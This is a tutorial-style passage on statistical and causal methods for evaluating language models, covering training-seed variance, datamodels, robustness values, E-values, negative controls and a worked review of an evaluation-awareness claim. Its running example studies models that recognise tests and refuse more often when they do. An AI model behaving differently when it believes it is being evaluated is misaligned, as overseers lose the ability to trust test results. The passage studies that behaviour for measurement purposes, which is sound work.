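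### Controlled runs and random seeds

The surest way to learn the effect of a training choice is to train models that differ only in that choice. Liu and colleagues did this for two of their associations, training 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of data for 10 billion tokens each.

The results largely agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was a good compromise between language and programming. TruthfulQA performance generally worsened with more web data, but on one of the two measures the model with 50% web data did slightly better than the one with 30%. Liu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that their method can guide training decisions, and they say that causal claims need experiments.

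The controlled runs remove confounding by developer, so they are much stronger evidence of an effect than the original associations. But the models were small and trained only briefly, and the best share of code could be different for a model 100 times larger.

Chance is another possible explanation for the exception with web data. Two runs with identical settings produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose the standard deviation between such runs is 1.5 points on a benchmark. If an evaluator trains one model with a treatment and one without, the standard error of the difference is

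√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points.

Suppose the standard deviation between training runs of the same kind is 1.5 points. With one run of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so even a difference of 3 points would be only 1.4 standard errors. With five runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.5 × √(2/5) = 0.95 points. The 95% interval would still extend about 2.2 points either side of the estimate, which allows for the imprecision of estimating the variation between runs from only ten runs. The evaluator would need about nine or ten runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points.

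Asking more questions reduces the sampling error in each model's score but not the variation between runs. If each model answers 1,000 questions and gets about half right, the sampling error in its score is 1.6 points. With 10,000 questions, it falls to 0.5 points, but the variation between runs is still 1.5 points. A very long test would measure precisely how much two particular models differ, but it wouldn't show whether the treatment caused the difference.

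"Seed" can refer to a generation seed or a training seed. Feng and colleagues used several generation seeds, which produce different answers from the same model, but their three OLMo 3 checkpoints all came from one training run. The error bars therefore don't include variation between training runs. A second RLVR run from the same DPO checkpoint might have produced a larger or smaller rise in VEA.

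Choosing the best of several runs adds a bias. If a developer trains five models with a new method and compares the best with a single run of the old one, the new method will appear 1.7 points better on average even if it has no effect.

Questions can form clusters too. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a controlled study of reward training, rated 40 outputs from each version of a model, drawn from only eight task templates. The paper states that its confidence intervals ignore this clustering. If each template supplied five outputs, and outputs from the same template had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of an estimated rate would be three times as large as for independent outputs. For a rate near 50%, the standard error would be 13.7 percentage points instead of 7.9.

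### Randomising the training data

Randomisation can also show which parts of the training data matter. A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's output from the examples in its training set. To build one, researchers train many models, each on a random subset of the data. Let z_i = 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and let Y be the output of interest, such as the model's score on one question. The regression is

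Y = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + error.

This regression looks like the one across released models, but a random draw decides which training examples are included, so nothing can be a common cause of an example's inclusion and the output. Including one example also doesn't affect whether another is included, so no predictor is a mediator for any other. Reading every coefficient as an effect, which is the Table 2 fallacy in other regressions, is therefore correct here.

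Each coefficient is an average over random choices of the other examples, so it depends on the size of the subsets. Suppose two examples contain the same fact, and a model answers a question correctly if it has seen either one. If each subset contains half the data, adding one example helps only when the other is absent, which happens half the time, so each coefficient is 0.5. If each subset contains 90% of the data, each coefficient is about 0.1. Removing one of the two examples from the full dataset would have no effect.

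A coefficient near zero therefore doesn't show that a fact is unimportant, because the training data may contain many copies of it. Backup components create the same difficulty for patching. Removing both examples together would show their joint effect, but the regression above can't predict it accurately without a term for the product z₁z₂.

The main obstacle is the number of training runs required. A training set may contain millions of examples, each with its own coefficient, and ordinary least squares needs more runs than coefficients. If researchers assume that only a few examples matter for any one output, they can estimate the coefficients from fewer runs. They can also randomise whole sources of data, such as code repositories, forums or encyclopedias, which leaves fewer coefficients to estimate.

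Randomising sources is also more efficient than testing them one at a time. Suppose a developer has ten sources and enough compute for about 32 small runs, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Testing each source separately needs 11 versions of the dataset, one complete and ten that each leave out a different source. Three runs of each version give a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/3) = 1.2 points for each source's estimated effect.

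If the developer instead includes or excludes every source in a balanced random pattern, each source is present in 16 runs and absent from 16. The standard error of each source's estimated effect is 1.5 × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 0.53 points, because every run provides information about all ten sources. Each estimate is an average over different combinations of the other sources. A developer who plans to use nearly all the sources should therefore include each one in more than half the runs, although this makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

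## Checking how far an estimate can be trusted

Evaluators who rely on adjustment can never be sure they have recorded every confounder. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away the result, but such analyses are still rare. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, counted 64 papers in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

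### The robustness value

The omitted-variable formula needs the confounder's effect in units that nobody has measured. Cinelli and Hazlett replace these units with two shares of variance. Let R²_F be the share of the feature's variance that the missing confounder would explain, out of what the recorded controls leave unexplained. Let R²_Y be the same share for refusal, out of what the controls and the feature leave unexplained. Then

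|bias| = standard error × √(df × R²_Y × R²_F / (1 − R²_F)),

where df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of rollouts minus the number of coefficients.

The robustness value (RV) is the strength at which a confounder with equal shares, R²_F = R²_Y, would reduce the estimate to zero. It requires only the t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error:

f = |t| / √df

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

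Suppose a high feature raises refusals by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 5 points and 400 degrees of freedom. Then t = 4, f = 4/20 = 0.2 and

RV = ½ (√(0.0016 + 0.16) − 0.04) = 0.18.

To remove the whole effect, a missing confounder would therefore have to explain about 18% of the remaining variance in both the feature and refusal. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 with each, after allowing for the other variables. The 18% is neither the probability that the result is wrong nor the share of the effect due to confounding.

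A confounder that explains less than 18% of the remaining variance in both the feature and refusal can't bring the estimate to zero, but it can shrink it. One that explains 10% of each would reduce the estimate from 20 points to about 9. A confounder that explains less than 18% of one can still bring the estimate to zero if it explains enough of the other. For example, 10% of the feature and 36% of refusal would be enough. If the confounder explained all the remaining variance in refusal, it would need to explain only 3.8% of the feature.

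Making the result merely non-significant at the 5% level takes less, about 10% on both counts.

The same t-value is much less reassuring in a large sample. With t = 4 and 40,000 degrees of freedom, f is 0.02 and the RV is only 2%.

### Comparing a missing confounder with a recorded one

It is hard to know whether a missing confounder could plausibly explain 18% of anything. A comparison with a recorded control can help. Suppose the regression already includes a rating of how dangerous each prompt's topic is, and that this rating explains 5% of the variance in the feature and 10% of the variance in refusal that the other variables leave unexplained. Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas give the most damage that a missing confounder could do if it were one, two or three times as strong as the rating:

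| Strength relative to the topic rating | Share of the feature | Share of refusal | Estimate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.3% | 12.3% | 12 points |
| Twice | 10.5% | 24.8% | 3 points |
| Three times | 15.8% | 37.5% | −7 points |

The shares in the first row are slightly larger than 5% and 10%, partly because the rating is already in the regression and less variance is left to explain. Inserting the rating's own 5% and 10% into the bias formula can be badly misleading. Cinelli and Hazlett simulate a treatment with no effect and two equally strong, independent confounders, one recorded and one missing. The estimate is 0.5, and under the informal comparison a missing confounder like the recorded one would appear to reduce it only to 0.31, whereas the correct calculation reduces it to zero. The treatment is a collider between the two confounders, so controlling for it distorts how strongly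 the recorded one appears related to the outcome.

Whether an estimate seems trustworthy can depend on which observed variable a hypothetical confounder is compared with. In *sensemakr*, a tutorial for software that performs these calculations, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett use a survey of refugees from Darfur. Those injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, with an RV of 13.9%. A confounder three times as strong as gender would reduce the difference to 0.030, but one only a fifth as strong as home village would reverse it, to −0.068. They argue that even a confounder that strong is unlikely, because village was by far the most important influence on both injury and attitudes.

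Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold for a good robustness value, because 15% may be reassuring when researchers know how the treatment arose but worthless when they don't. They also warn that comparing a missing confounder with a weak control makes any result look robust.

Estimates based on model internals need particular caution because the prompt almost completely determines the value of a feature read at the prompt's last token. Unrecorded properties of the prompt therefore jointly explain nearly all the variance in the feature that the controls don't explain. The estimate can be trusted only if most of those properties have little to do with refusal.

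### The E-value

For a ratio of two rates, VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a similar measure, the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the first section's 1,000 rollouts, the adjusted refusal rates were 50% with a high feature and 30% with a low one. The risk ratio is therefore 1.67, which gives an E-value of 2.7. To account for the whole ratio, a missing confounder would have to be at least 2.7 times as common in high-feature rollouts as in low-feature ones and make refusal at least 2.7 times as likely, even after adjusting for blatancy. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The lower end of the risk ratio's 95% interval is about 1.37, which gives an E-value of 2.1.

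Blatancy easily exceeds the E-value. Blatant prompts were four times as common among high-feature rollouts, and they made refusal up to five times as likely. A second confounder like blatancy could therefore account for the whole adjusted ratio. Not every confounder that reaches the E-value would do so, because a rare one, for example, causes less bias.

The E-value and the p-value can rank results differently. In VanderWeele and Ding's examples, the association between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. The association with ovarian cancer had a weaker p-value, 0.006, but an E-value of 3.4.

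Neither the E-value nor the RV detects a mediator among the controls or a filter that removed the wrong rollouts.

### Omitted variables when the prompts change

Missing variables also affect predictions of how a model will perform on new kinds of input. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, consider an evaluator who has correct answers for one set of texts, the source, but wants to know the model's average loss on another, the target. The usual approach is to give more weight to source texts that resemble the target. This corrects for differences that the numerical representation of the text captures, but not for others, such as who wrote the text.

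They derive an upper bound on the target loss:

worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + S × σ × ν.

Here σ measures how poorly the representation predicts the loss, ν grows as the source and target become less alike, and S is the assumed strength of the omitted variables. If the adjusted estimate of a model's error rate is 20%, with σ = 0.4, ν = 1.1 and S = 0.1, the worst case is 24.4%.

One experiment tested GPT-4.1 on school competition problems from the MATH dataset and on altered versions of them. The usual adjustment overestimated the model's performance on the altered problems, especially those whose underlying logic had changed. The worst-case estimate falls as S rises, so it had to match the model's true performance at some value. Lin and colleagues found that value by using the true results, so the experiment doesn't show that an evaluator without those results would have chosen it.

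The matching values are still informative because they were much larger for problems with changed logic than for problems with only superficial changes, as they should be if S reflects what the representation misses.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to minimise the worst-case loss. On product reviews where they had hidden some variables, this helped more when the hidden variables mattered more. When the target was sentences with a different intended emotion, or comments from a different social network, performance improved at first as S rose and then declined, so assuming too much hidden bias can also reduce performance.

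An evaluator who uses safety tests to predict refusals in ordinary use has a similar problem. But the method works only if every kind of target text has some chance of appearing in the source, so if all the labelled prompts look like tests, it can't provide a bound for prompts that don't.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, so any association reveals a bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds: an outcome that the treatment can't affect, and a treatment that can't affect the outcome. Either kind must also share the sources of bias in the main comparison.

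A different model's refusals can serve as a negative-control outcome. Suppose the evaluator runs models A and B separately on the same prompts and adjusts for blatancy. When the feature is high in A, A refuses 20 percentage points more often and B refuses 8 points more often. A's activations can't influence B, so unless the 8-point difference is due to chance, some unrecorded property of the prompts probably affects both the feature and refusals. This check can't detect a confounder that arises in A's own reasoning, such as how much of that reasoning happens to be about harm.

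B's evaluation-awareness feature can serve as a negative-control treatment. The evaluator regresses A's refusals on blatancy and both models' features. B's feature can't affect A's answers, so its coefficient should be close to zero. If it isn't, the prompts may differ in some unrecorded way that affects both B's feature and A's refusals. Noise in measuring A's feature could also produce a nonzero coefficient, because B's feature would then help predict the true value of A's.

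In a steering experiment, the evaluator can run the steering code with a strength of zero. If refusals change, the two arms must differ in something else, such as their sampling settings. (Steering along a random direction is a different check, because it can change refusals by disturbing the model.)

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn against reading too much into either outcome of such a test. A null result may come from biases that cancel or from a small sample, and a slight bias in the negative control can accompany a large one in the main estimate. If model B refuses 98% of all prompts, for example, its refusals vary too little to show much of an association. The evaluator also cannot subtract B's 8 points from A's 20, because the same property of a prompt may affect the two models by different amounts.

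Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which bias to expect and what will count as a null result. They also describe a method by Schuemie and colleagues that uses many negative controls to estimate how large the bias usually is. Suppose 40 negative controls give an average estimate of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points beyond sampling error. A main estimate of 8 points with a standard error of 2 would normally be four standard errors from zero. After adjusting for the average bias and its spread, it is only (8 − 4) / √(3² + 2²) = 1.1 standard errors from zero. This assumes that the main estimate's bias comes from the same normal distribution as the negative controls' biases.

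### Coefficients that stay stable and coefficients that move

Researchers often add controls one at a time and treat a stable coefficient as a sign that little confounding remains. Stability is weak evidence of this, because the added controls may be unrelated to the missing confounder. In the first section's example, an evaluator who never recorded blatancy might control for the prompt's language, the time of the run and the name of the server. If none of these were related to blatancy, the feature or refusal, the coefficient would stay near 0.44, even though the true effect is 0.20.

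Oster's δ, a popular measure in economics, makes the argument more formal. It measures how strongly missing variables would have to be related to the treatment, relative to the recorded ones, to remove the effect. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, point out that δ assumes the missing variables are uncorrelated with the recorded controls. This is rarely plausible. For example, a prompt's topic is probably related to its blatancy.

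Cinelli and Hazlett add that δ is hard to interpret because it also depends on how the variables relate to the outcome. In their example, the missing variable's effects on the treatment and the outcome are both half as large as the recorded variable's, yet δ equals 1, which researchers usually take to mean that the two variables are equally important.

When adding a variable changes a coefficient, the change doesn't show which estimate is right. Adding blatancy changed the estimate from 0.44 to 0.20, and the new estimate was correct. In the linear example with a mediator, adding VEA changed the estimate from 0.3 to 0.1, but the original was the correct total effect. The regression output looks much the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the causal graph.

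### Choosing controls after seeing the results

If evaluators can choose their controls after seeing the estimates, they can often choose their conclusion. The first section's example allows four regressions with blatancy and VEA as possible controls:

| Controls | Estimated effect of the feature |
|---|---|
| None | 44 points |
| VEA | 34 points |
| Blatancy | 20 points |
| Blatancy and VEA | 10 points |

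Someone who expected evaluation awareness to matter could report 44 points as the result of the simplest analysis, and someone who doubted it could report 10 points as the result of the most thorough one. Both could be acting honestly, because people tend to stop looking for problems once a result matches what they expected.

The remedy is to write down the effect to be estimated, the causal graph, the control variables and the rules for dropping rollouts before computing any estimate. Evaluators of language models can do this more easily than most researchers because they can explore one batch of prompts freely, settle on an analysis, and then apply it to new prompts. If they later find a mistake in the plan, they can correct it and report both results.

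The online textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks* describes another approach, specification-curve analysis, which reports the results of all defensible analyses rather than a selected few. This works well for choices that the graph leaves open, such as whether to treat a blatancy score as linear or categorical, but badly if the analyses estimate different things. For example, the four estimates above average 27 points, which is neither the total effect nor the direct effect.

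### Is the graph only guesswork?

One objection to fixing a graph in advance is that it only formalises a guess, because nobody knows all the causes of a refusal and two competent evaluators may draw different graphs.

Anyone who regresses refusal on the feature and blatancy, and calls the feature's coefficient its total effect, has assumed that blatancy is not a mediator and that no confounder is missing, even if they never drew a graph. Cinelli and colleagues conclude from their seventeen graphs that nobody can classify a control as good or bad without knowing the causal structure.

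This reply doesn't make the guess correct, but writing the graph down lets other people challenge it. In a language model, some of the arrows need little guessing, because a token can't affect activations that the model computed before it. Data can contradict other assumptions in the graph, as in the first section's check on the missing arrow from blatancy to VEA. If two graphs remain plausible, the evaluator can report the estimate under each. A large difference between the estimates is a good reason to run an experiment.

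### Reviewing a claim

In an invented evaluation report, an evaluator claims that recognising a test makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. The evaluator ran 500 prompts once each, measured the evaluation-awareness feature at the end of each prompt, and dropped 95 runs that reached the token limit before giving an answer. Using a regression on the other 405 runs that controlled for blatancy and VEA, the evaluator estimated that a high feature value raised refusals by 12 points, with a standard error of 5.

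Readers want to know how much refusals would fall if the model didn't recognise tests, which is a total effect over all 500 prompts. The regression controls for VEA, so it estimates at most a direct effect. It also estimates the effect of the feature, which may not be the same as recognising a test.

The first section's graph applies here too, with one more variable: whether a run finishes. This depends on the feature, since a model may reason for longer when it detects signs of a test, and on refusal, since refusals are short.

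The regression should keep blatancy as a control because it is a confounder. Blatancy has no labelling error, since the evaluator set it when writing the prompts. VEA is a mediator, so the regression should leave it out. When VEA is removed, the estimate from the 405 finished runs rises to 17 points.

**The dropped cases.** Finishing is a collider, so dropping unfinished runs can create bias. Suppose the evaluator lets the 95 runs continue and the model complies in all of them:

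| Prompt | Feature | Refusals | Finished runs | Refusal rate, finished runs | All runs | Refusal rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | High | 105 | 128 | 82% | 150 | 70% |
| Blatant | Low | 60 | 86 | 70% | 100 | 60% |
| Subtle | High | 30 | 65 | 46% | 100 | 30% |
| Subtle | Low | 30 | 126 | 24% | 150 | 20% |

With every run included, the effect is 10 points for both kinds of prompt. The original estimate of 12 points was close only because the two mistakes partly cancelled. Controlling for VEA had lowered the estimate, and dropping runs had raised it.

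**Sensitivity.** The new estimate has a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95% interval from 2 to 18. To reduce it to zero, a missing confounder would have to explain 10% of the remaining variance in both the feature and refusal (the robustness value, or RV). Explaining 2% of each would be enough to make the estimate lose significance. Adjusting for a missing confounder as strong as blatancy could reduce the estimate to about 1 point. The prompts also differ in topic and wording, which the evaluator didn't record and which could easily affect both the feature and refusal.

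The evaluator can therefore report that, among equally blatant prompts, refusals were about 10 points more common when the feature was high. To claim that the feature caused the difference, they would need to record topic and wording, or change the feature and run the same prompts again.
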